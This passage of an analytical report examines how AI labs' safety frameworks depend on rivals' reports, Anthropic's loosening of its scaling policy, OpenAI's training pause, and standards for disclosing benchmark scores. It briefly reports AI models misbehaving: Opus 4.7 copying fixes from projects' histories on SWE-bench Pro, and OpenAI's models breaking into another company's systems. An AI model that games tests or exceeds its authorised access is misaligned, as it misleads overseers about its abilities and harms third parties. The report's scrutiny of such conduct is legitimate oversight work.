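Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what the researchers shared or identified the policy it says they broke, and the researchers have an obvious reason to favor their own account. The two accounts are partly compatible, since someone whose job is to talk to evaluators could still share something a policy forbids. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about five weeks later, which is evidence against the idea that it wanted to keep METR out but doesn't show whether the dismissals were fair.

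The effect on other employees doesn't depend on the answer. The researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and act in ways that had been normal in their work. The researchers are not neutral witnesses, but the fear would be reasonable, because an employee who knows that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with an evaluator, and doesn't know what they did wrong, has good reason to avoid evaluators.

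OpenAI's later terms make it safer for some employees to talk to Apollo Research but make other conversations harder. Apollo Research may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and those employees know that the contact is allowed. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before a substantive conversation, according to NPR. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. If an employee with a concern decides not to approach the assessors, the assessors' report will contain no sign of it.

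## How safety commitments depend on rivals' reports

Several labs have written safety frameworks in which their duties depend on what competitors do. Some of these competitor clauses let a lab weaken its safeguards when a rival is reckless, while others require it to strengthen them when rivals are careful. To apply either kind, a lab has to judge a competitor's models and safeguards, often from little more than the competitor's own reports. Even an outside evaluator sees only part of what happens inside a lab, and a competing lab sees much less.

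### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI announced its clause in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It sets four conditions:

1. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
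3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The announcement does not specify what the safeguards must be more protective than. The natural reading is the rival's safeguards, in which case a careless rival would set a low bar. The third condition is stricter, but it also involves a comparison, because a second dangerous model may add little to overall risk once a first is available.

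OpenAI therefore has to believe that a rival's model is dangerous and that the rival's safeguards are worse than its own. It can check some of this without trusting the rival. The clause applies only after a release, so OpenAI can buy access, make dangerous requests and see what the model refuses. It ran similar tests on Claude in its 2025 exchange with Anthropic. But OpenAI cannot test from outside how well a rival protects a model against theft, or how the rival's staff use it.

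A rival's admission that it lacks a safeguard is also easier to believe than its claim to have one, because a lab has little reason to lie about lacking one. OpenAI could reasonably accept such an admission. An accusation by a third company would be weaker evidence, and the first condition, rigorous confirmation, should stop OpenAI from acting on it alone. But the announcement doesn't define rigorous confirmation or give anyone outside OpenAI the job of checking it.

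In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework demands, encourages or merely allows, and reached the conclusion stated in the title. The competitor clause fits that criticism because it is a permission, and OpenAI decides when its conditions hold.

OpenAI may soon change the clause. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document, most of which dated to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

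### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in 2024, broadened the exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

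Williams and Freund explain that before the third version, in February 2026, Anthropic started from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from a lower level and commits to more only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. So if Anthropic knows nothing about its rivals, it has no duty to go beyond the lower level, whereas under the old policy it would have had to keep its safeguards high because it had no grounds for using the exception.

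The current rules are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. They cover three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must believe | What it then commits to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
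| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

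To count as "highly capable," Anthropic's models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress must have doubled. In the second case, automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. The July revision ruled out cases where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors keep the overall pace level.

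Anthropic estimated in the public version of its August risk report that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two, so the two commitments that involve delay have probably not taken effect. The commitment to match a rival's better safeguard already applies, but it does not require Anthropic to hold anything back.

The first two scenarios also leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all close to a highly capable model, and one competitor has strong safeguards but the other doesn't. Neither commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor has strong safety measures. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but that leaves the decision to its own judgment.

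Under the policy, if Anthropic concludes that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own models add relatively little, it must describe in its risk report what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision. If that argument played a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

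Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that in many cases "we will not have enough information to determine that the relevant ...". It hopes that other developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of safety, meaning evidence that outsiders can understand and check.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good if only one developer adopts them. Google DeepMind warns that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protections. It would therefore have to judge what protections developers across the field have adopted, but the framework sets no standard of evidence for that judgment.

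Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) depends on rivals less directly. Its thresholds are based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If attackers could already get the same help from a competitor's model, Meta could argue that its own model would not uniquely enable the catastrophe. That argument would depend on an estimate of what the competitor's model can do and how easily attackers can misuse it.

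xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets limits on its own models' test results, such as answering fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information. xAI can measure this without knowing anything about a rival. Such a limit is easier to apply than a competitor clause, though it gives xAI no reason to improve when others do.

### How much confidence restraint requires

A simple example shows how a rival's report can affect a lab's decision. Suppose a lab can either hold back a dangerous model until it has adequate safeguards or go ahead now. Holding back is worth 4 to the lab if its rival also has adequate safeguards, and 0 if the rival does not, because the lab loses ground and the danger remains. Going ahead is worth 3 either way. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

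If the lab believes with probability p that its rival has adequate safeguards, holding back is worth 4p on average, which exceeds 3 only when p is above 75%.

Suppose that the lab starts at 60%, too low for restraint, and the rival then reports that its safeguards are adequate. Assume that a rival with adequate safeguards would always say so. Let f be the chance that a rival without them would make the same claim. By Bayes' rule, the lab's new confidence is

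p = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4f)

If f is 20%, confidence rises to 88% and the lab holds back. If f is 80%, confidence rises only to 65% and the lab goes ahead. The decision changes when f is 50%, which gives a confidence of exactly 75%. Even an honest rival can fail to persuade the lab to hold back if the lab thinks a dishonest rival would be too likely to say the same thing.

The lab's starting belief also matters. If it starts at 50%, the lab will hold back only if f is below 33%, but at 70% it will hold back even with f as high as 78%.

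The model accounts for competition separately, through the value of going ahead. If going ahead is worth 3.6, the lab needs to be 90% confident in the rival's safeguards before it will hold back, and even the more credible report doesn't raise its confidence that far. If going ahead is worth more than 4, no report would change the lab's decision, because going ahead is better even if the rival is certain to have adequate safeguards. When both labs are in this situation and both would be better off if both held back, economists call it a prisoner's dilemma. If going ahead is worth only 2, however, the lab would hold back at its original 60% confidence without any report. Distrust and competition can therefore each lead a lab to go ahead, but more credible reports help only with distrust.

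Having several rivals makes restraint harder. Anthropic's second scenario requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If a lab is 88% confident that each of three rivals has adequate safeguards, and the three are independent, it is only 69% confident that all of them do. With four rivals, the figure is 61%. To be 75% confident about all four, it would need to be 93% confident about each. Starting from 60%, it could reach 93% only if a rival without safeguards would claim to have them no more than 11% of the time.

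Even partial checking can make rivals' reports more credible. Suppose that 80% of rivals without safeguards would claim to have them, but an evaluator catches half of these false claims before publication. The effective value of f, the share of rivals without safeguards whose false claims are published, falls to 40%. A report that passes the check then raises confidence that a given rival has safeguards from 60% to 79%.

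In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield make a more general argument for cooperation. Companies ordinarily have reasons to make safe products, including customer demand, liability and regulation. But when these are weak, competition can push every company to invest less in safety than they would all prefer. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: greater trust that others will cooperate, a larger shared benefit if everyone does, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain from taking advantage of others' cooperation, and a greater shared harm if nobody cooperates.

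Trust is only one item on that list. The other four concern the payoffs, so companies can sometimes make cooperation possible without trusting one another more. If holding back alone were worth 2 in the model instead of 0, the lab would need only 50% confidence. Askell and colleagues recommend joint research on shared problems, greater openness to outside oversight, and incentives to meet high standards. They also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about how hostile competitors are, since a company that wrongly expects others to race may race too. Their argument is about incentives and predates labs' safety frameworks, so it does not show how labs actually respond to one another's reports.

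### Which accusations matter

An accusation about safeguards affects the model directly. If a lab claims that its filters stop dangerous requests and someone shows that they do not, its rivals should raise their estimate of f for that lab. OpenAI's silence about the wiki incident is also relevant to this estimate, because it concerned how the company reports failures of control.

An accusation about a coding or mathematics score does not directly affect safety commitments. xAI's use of 64 attempts for a Grok 3 mathematics result showed how it chose to present that result, but not how good its safeguards against biological weapons were. A competitor could reject xAI's chart and still believe a well-documented safety test.

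Anthropic's first scenario is an exception, because it depends on how capable rivals are. If Anthropic had a highly capable model and a competitor's inflated scores made the competitor look close behind, Anthropic might conclude that it had no clear lead, and its commitment to delay would not apply. An exaggerated marketing claim could therefore weaken a safety commitment even if no lab accused another of anything, and a rival's accurate criticism of the scores would help keep the commitment in force. However, benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether a model can replace a company's researchers, so Anthropic should want better evidence than the scores published at launch.

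Accusing a lab of exaggerating danger can lower competitors' confidence in its future restraint, even though the accusation does not concern the quality of any safeguard. When Altman called the restriction of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", he implied that Anthropic had other reasons for holding the model back. A competitor who believed this would see the restriction as weak evidence that Anthropic would ever accept a real loss for safety.

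Accusations about marketing can also affect safety commitments if they change how honest people think a company is in general. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 75% chance that its rival is scrupulous, with an f of 20%, and a 25% chance that it is unscrupulous, with an f of 80%. The average f is 35%, so a report of adequate safeguards raises the lab's confidence in them from 60% to 81%. Now suppose the rival publishes a misleading benchmark chart. If unscrupulous labs do this twice as often as scrupulous ones, the same safety report raises confidence only to 77%, which is still enough for restraint. If they do it three times as often, confidence rises to exactly 75%, and if they do it six times as often, to only 71%.

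The damage depends on whether misleading charts are reliable evidence of dishonesty about safety. Flattering claims are common. Google compared a result based on 32 sampled answers with a GPT-4 result based on one, OpenAI advertised 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without mentioning the 62.7%, and Anthropic gave the public a firmer statement about its research speed than it gave METR. When most labs do this, finding that one lab does it reveals little about how that lab differs from the others. Fabricating a result would be much stronger evidence of dishonesty because it is rarer and harder to excuse.

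Spillover is also more likely when readers can't check the safety claim any other way. A lab that has tested a rival's filters doesn't need to infer their quality from the rival's marketing. But a lab may have to rely mostly on the rival's general reputation to judge its security against theft or the behaviour of an unreleased model.

Labs respond to disclosures about safety, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. But that disclosure was bad news, which is easy to believe. The example does not show that a lab would accept good news from a competitor, or that a dispute over benchmarks would make it less willing to do so.

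### Why Anthropic loosened its policy

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause is the best available test of whether distrust weakens safety commitments. Distrust helps explain the decision only if Anthropic made it at least partly because it could not believe what its rivals reported about their safety.

Anthropic (2026) mostly blamed a combination of three other problems. Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they made a weak public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. For example, the research organization RAND had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

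Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more emphasis on competition. He told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues similarly in the policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

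Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives a different emphasis in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Karnofsky attributes the revision "first and foremost" to design flaws in the old policy. One flaw was that the threat of a pause created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were below the thresholds, though Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. Another was that the more distant safety goals were so daunting that they no longer gave staff a useful target.

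These accounts are more alike than they first appear. Karnofsky considered a pause a design flaw largely because Anthropic would have been pausing alone. He allows that slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry did the same, but considers that implausible. The post rejects the idea that the race is a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the model, going ahead is worth more than 4 to those companies, so Anthropic could fully believe their safety reports and still expect them to race.

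*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that if "all of our competitors are transparently doing the right thing" about catastrophic risk, Anthropic is committed to doing at least as well. The word "transparently" makes evidence part of the condition, so on Kaplan's account better reports from rivals could in principle lead to stronger safeguards at Anthropic. On Karnofsky's account they would help much less, because the main obstacle is what some rivals want to do.

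Doubt about rivals clearly shaped one part of the policy, the competitor commitments. Karnofsky defends their vagueness by saying that Anthropic finds it very hard to know how good its competitors' safeguards are, or even how capable their internal models are. A stricter clause might have committed Anthropic to a pause that nobody thought wise. But Karnofsky was describing a lack of information. Rivals keep much of their work secret, so Anthropic would have had this difficulty even if nobody had published a misleading chart.

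The timing also makes it less likely that public accusations were a major cause. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he started before the Llama 4 affair and well before the disputes over Mythos Preview, SWE-bench Pro and ARC-AGI-3. Earlier disputes could have had some effect, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor Karnofsky's post mentions any.

A less flattering possibility is that Anthropic dropped a rule because it would soon have had to follow it. On February 10, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but warned that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. The new policy removed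 that threshold. These events also fit Karnofsky's description of the pressure, and the evidence for the less flattering explanation is only circumstantial. Anthropic had long discussed a similar policy internally, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

All of the direct evidence comes from Anthropic and its employees, and saying that competitors left it no choice is convenient for a company that also wanted to keep selling. Williams and Freund, who do not work at Anthropic, think the collective action problem is real and largely accept the company's reasons. They prefer dropping the commitment openly to keeping it. If Anthropic had kept it, the company would have either fallen behind when it paused or used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that its own models added little risk.

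Competition therefore explains the loosening much better than distrust of rivals' evidence does. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), agreeing not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" may mean that Anthropic did not count on those promises, but neither its announcement nor Karnofsky's post contains an accusation that a rival misreported its safeguards. Doubt about what rivals were doing mainly affected what replaced the old commitment. Because the new policy requires strong evidence before Anthropic has to do more, distrust could matter more in future than it did in February.

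### What the broken commitment did to trust

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic damaged trust by changing its policy. He gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, and does not think it should have paused merely because it had once said it would. But he argues that people had relied on the commitment, and that abandoning it made future coordination harder among labs and between labs and governments.

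Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so the disagreement is partly about what it had led people to expect. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger maintains that the comment described those conditions and did not promise that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, reports that employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound Anthropic. Another employee, Drake Thomas, defends the new policy but concedes that Anthropic and many of its staff showed poor judgment in making the early commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be.

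Mowshowitz also objects to the new promise to match competitors, which he compares to promising to be as responsible as the least responsible major rival. His comparison is harsher than the text of the appendix, which requires Anthropic to match its competitors only when all of them can make a strong case for safety. It is fairer when one of them can't, because Anthropic then has no commitment to delay. Mowshowitz still expects Anthropic to choose to do better than that standard. He has also promised to admit error publicly if it ever accepts a long and costly pause.

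In the model, a broken promise lowers a rival's initial confidence in the lab that broke it. If a competitor's confidence in Anthropic fell from 60% to 50%, Anthropic's next safety report would have to be more credible to have the same effect. Accusations also reduce confidence, but here the evidence is Anthropic's own conduct. This loss of confidence may also be more serious, because the conduct concerned a safety commitment and nobody has to infer anything from a benchmark.

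It is harder to show that any rival acted on this loss of trust. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to lower their own commitments without offering more transparency in return. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. If one of them later weakened its framework, the timing would be only circumstantial evidence that Anthropic's change was the cause, since that company would face the same competition and could have made the same decision independently.

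### OpenAI's pause in August

Six months later, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for anyone else. After the Hugging Face breach and early signs that Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did many other tasks involving Astra. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the work it monitored.

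OpenAI did not mention what rivals were doing when it explained the pause. It did not invoke its competitor clause, although it could have tried to argue that other labs had weaker protections. This is evidence against the view that labs will restrain themselves only when they trust one another.

But the pause was fairly easy for OpenAI to accept. Its models had just broken into another company's systems, and continuing carelessly could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and government action, so OpenAI had reason to pause even if no rival did. The pause was also short compared with the one Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy might require, which could have lasted years. The episode shows that a lab will accept a delay of weeks to deal with a danger to itself, but it is weak evidence of whether a lab would accept a delay long enough to lose the lead.

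### Cooperation between hostile rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic also kept making agreements while they argued. On November 9, 2026, both signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with Microsoft, seven other companies and six countries, including France and Canada. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

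The promise to share alerts could be useful even between companies that distrust each other, because an alert is an admission that something went wrong and the recipient has little reason to suspect exaggeration. The greater danger is that a company stays silent, as OpenAI did about the wiki, and the Call provides no way to detect that. Signing the Call required little trust because it does not oblige a signatory to hold back a model if the others do.

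The two companies went further on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). Their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the techniques that keep digital information secret, and the companies had told the US government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The US National Security Agency had asked for a pause in the research, according to a *New York Times* report summarized by Digg, but the companies did not announce one.

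This is better evidence of cooperation than the Paris Call because each company described specific restrictions on valuable research. Public hostility did not prevent them from working together, since this came three months after their dispute over OSWorld scores and eight months after Altman's remark about Mythos Preview.

The circumstances were unusually favourable, however. Both companies would suffer if attackers learned to break the encryption that protects their systems. A government agency already knew about the weaknesses and was pressing them to act, so neither had to rely entirely on the other's word. Restricting access to the findings was also a smaller sacrifice than withholding a leading model from customers. In the terms Askell and colleagues use, the shared harm was large and the loss from cooperating alone was small.

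A harder test would be whether a lab would delay a profitable model because it believed a rival's account of the rival's own safeguards. Anthropic's appendix provides for such a delay, but only if Anthropic has a highly capable model and strong evidence about every competitor close to having one.

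## What a standard capability report would contain

Anthropic's policy requires strong evidence about competitors before its strictest commitments apply, but labs have no agreed format for reporting even an ordinary test score. Since 2025, researchers and government bodies have proposed several formats. The proposals largely agree on what a lab should disclose about a score it publishes, but they do much less to address how labs choose which scores to publish.

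### The main proposals

The most detailed standard, STREAM, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies, before setting out its criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. A lab should explain, for example, which result would rule a danger in or out, how many questions the test has, how testers got the model to perform well, and how human experts score. It should also state how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. A lab can earn full marks for clearly describing a poor test, because STREAM grades only the report.

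The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance with a wider scope. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft asks evaluators to define what they are measuring, report the uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the test. It treats internet access as an especially important choice because a model may look up the answers. Comments closed on March 31, but NIST still listed no final version in early December. By then, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) had announced another draft, about measuring how much a model helps people with a task. ("SI" is short for superintelligence.) Comments on that draft close in February 2027.

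The draft of AI 800-2 already has some influence. Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, built on it in *Best Practice* (2026), which is mainly for outside evaluators. An evaluator who adjusts prompts or settings between runs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

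*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool that gathers published results, links each one to a description of the benchmark, and shows readers which details are missing. Earlier schemes, such as Eval Factsheets and EvalCards, relied on evaluators to fill in new documents, which Reuel and colleagues argue people have seldom kept up. The team includes Reuel and Hardy, the Stanford researchers who criticized OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra.

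| Proposal | Tests covered | What it asks for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | 28 criteria, from sample questions to disagreements among staff | Version 1 since August 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks on any subject | Purpose, test procedure, uncertainty, limited claims | Draft |
| International Network's best practice | Existing automated benchmarks, run by outsiders | Purpose, settings, a record of each adjustment | Published in July 2026 |
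| Evaluation Cards | Any published benchmark result | 28 fields, mostly collected automatically | In use on about 102,000 results |

All four are voluntary.

### How existing reports score

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all helped write STREAM, used it to grade three reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The reports came out before STREAM did, so the grades show where the labs started, not whether they later adopted the standard.

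OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. Together, the labs fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria on at least one test, so each could improve by copying the others. On a virology test, for instance, Google gave confidence intervals but not the scores of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no confidence intervals.

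None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They included no sample questions, no full account of how testers drew out the model's best performance, and no statement of what specific result would have proved the lab's conclusion wrong.

On the same virology test, the answer format affected whether o3 looked better than the older o1. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio, which built the test, later recommended asking for all the correct answers, which is harder. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so this looks like an honest choice. But readers who didn't know how much the format mattered would have concluded from OpenAI's report that o3 was no better at virology than o1, which is reassuring in a test for dangerous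 capabilities.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The human scores on the virology test came from the harder version, which makes the model look better by comparison, but readers can still learn far more about danger from the comparison with experts than from an improvement over the last Gemini.

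Reuel and colleagues found larger gaps in benchmark results generally. Of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule they examined, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, their database had results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none. These figures may understate what the labs disclosed, because a setting printed in a long system card counts as missing if nobody copied it into the database. Readers who rely on the public databases still wouldn't see that setting.

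Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organizations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 94 of them. Some of those differences must be noise, since the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the test.

### Eleven fields

A lab could publish the following eleven fields with any score. Most come from the four proposals. STREAM's checklist has no separate item for contamination, cost or later changes, so those fields come from other sources.

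| Field | What the lab would state | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, its active safety filters, and whether customers can use it | A special version, like Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena |
| Harness | The software, prompt, answer format and grading, with any departure from the usual method | A favorable setup quoted alone, like Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
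| Reasoning effort | The setting behind each score | The best setting picked separately for each test |
| Tools | What the model could run, search and read | Answers copied from the web or a project's history |
| Attempts | Tries per task, how they were combined, and how many runs and versions the lab discarded | Grok 3's 64 attempts against a rival's one, or the best of 27 variants |
| Number of items | Tasks used, tasks dropped, and why | A tiny test, or one without the model's worst tasks |
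| Uncertainty | A confidence interval and how the lab calculated it | A lead that chance could explain |
| Contamination screen | The method, the number of items flagged and the score without them, or "not run" | Memorized answers, and silence about them |
| Source of rivals' scores | Who ran each test, when, and with what settings | A carefully tuned new model set against old results for everyone else |
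| Cost | Money or computation per task | A higher score bought with much more computation |
| Log of changes | Old figure, new figure, date and reason | Unmarked edits after publication |

The Gemini example shows why a report on dangerous abilities would also need human scores. The uncertainty field should state what the interval covers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, recommends giving the range of scores to expect with a different set of similar questions. In February, NIST published separate guidance on calculating such ranges, AI 800-3, and demonstrated it with 22 models on three benchmarks.

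Some details could help attackers. For example, a full description of how testers got a model to discuss weapons would be close to a set of instructions. McCaslin and colleagues would let a lab leave such details out if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. ISED suggests one level of detail for the public, another for trusted institutions and a third for the developer, who needs to know about the weaknesses to fix them. Both solutions require readers to trust whoever saw the full version. But security is no reason to omit the number of questions, the number of attempts or the confidence interval, because these don't help an attacker.

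Small developers have a better case for an exemption, though only from part of the list. To run a test, a developer must already know the model version, harness and number of attempts, and writing them down takes little effort. Repeated runs and contamination screens can be expensive, and ARC Prize did not retest older models with its improved prompt because of the cost. The International Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have little money, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough. ISED would ask for more disclosure about riskier systems.

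Labs should therefore be allowed to enter "not run", so that readers don't have to guess whether they did a check. A blank contamination field would invite suspicion, and a lab that had run a screen would have to lie to enter "not run", which is a much bigger step than keeping quiet.

### Astra's hallucination rate

OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and back. As Reuel and Hardy complained to Forlini, the system card does not give the number of test items, and whether chance could explain the change depends heavily on that number. With 100 items, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance could easily produce a change of 2.2 points. With 500 items, the standard error would be 1.1 points, and the change would be about as large as chance normally produces. With 5,000 items, the standard error would be 0.35 points,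 and OpenAI would need an explanation other than chance.

The reasoning effort is also unclear. A general note on the page describes scores as "the maximum at any effort". On most tests the maximum is the best score, but here a lower rate is better, so the maximum would be the worst. OpenAI presumably meant the best result, in which case customers may see a higher rate at the setting they use.

A log of changes would help most. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol changed along with Astra's, from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Fresh runs of the test would be unlikely to return both models to exactly their original figures, 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. OpenAI more likely swapped in another set of results, or another way of grading them, and then restored the originals. Noise could still explain why the two sets differed. OpenAI's statement that it had "made fixes" fits this account but doesn't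 specify what it fixed or why it later undid the fix.

Vincent Sunn Chen, the benchmark researcher at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the edits, because labs are often still settling the model version, harness and grading in the last days before a launch. Chen told Forlini that the norm should be for companies to report what changed about a test whenever they revise a score. For Astra, that would have taken a line or two under the table. OpenAI's research teams already send their figures to a central team for publication, and that team could log the changes. Anthropic came close to this kind of reporting in June, when it corrected the Fable 5 system card and identified what had been wrong.

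### Opus 4.7's SWE-bench Pro score

The reporting of Claude Opus 4.7's 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro comes closer to meeting the list. The benchmark has 731 public problems, which gives the score a standard error of about 1.8 points, and Anthropic disclosed that its contamination screen had flagged some of them. But a complete contamination field would also have given the number of flagged problems, the cut-off for flagging them and the score on the rest. OpenAI would have had to enter the corresponding figures for GPT-5.5, or "not run".

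Datacurve later found Opus 4.7 copying fixes from the projects' own histories, but nobody outside Anthropic could be sure that the finding applied to the 64.3% score. The tools field could also have resolved this doubt with one sentence on whether the model could read the projects' later history.

Some faults lie in the benchmark itself, and a lab's own report would not reveal them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would record how the benchmark was reviewed, what was removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what was done to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also show a separate score for that part. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to internal benchmarks such as "Expert-SWE", on which OpenAI reported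 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without disclosing what the benchmark contained.

OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro shows why such a trail matters. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the 731 public problems, roughly 219, were broken, but did not publish a list. Opus 4.7 had solved about 470 of the 731. Its score on the remaining 512 would be 49% if it had solved every broken problem and 92% if it had solved none. Neither extreme is likely, but outsiders can't narrow the range without OpenAI's verdict and Anthropic's result for each problem.

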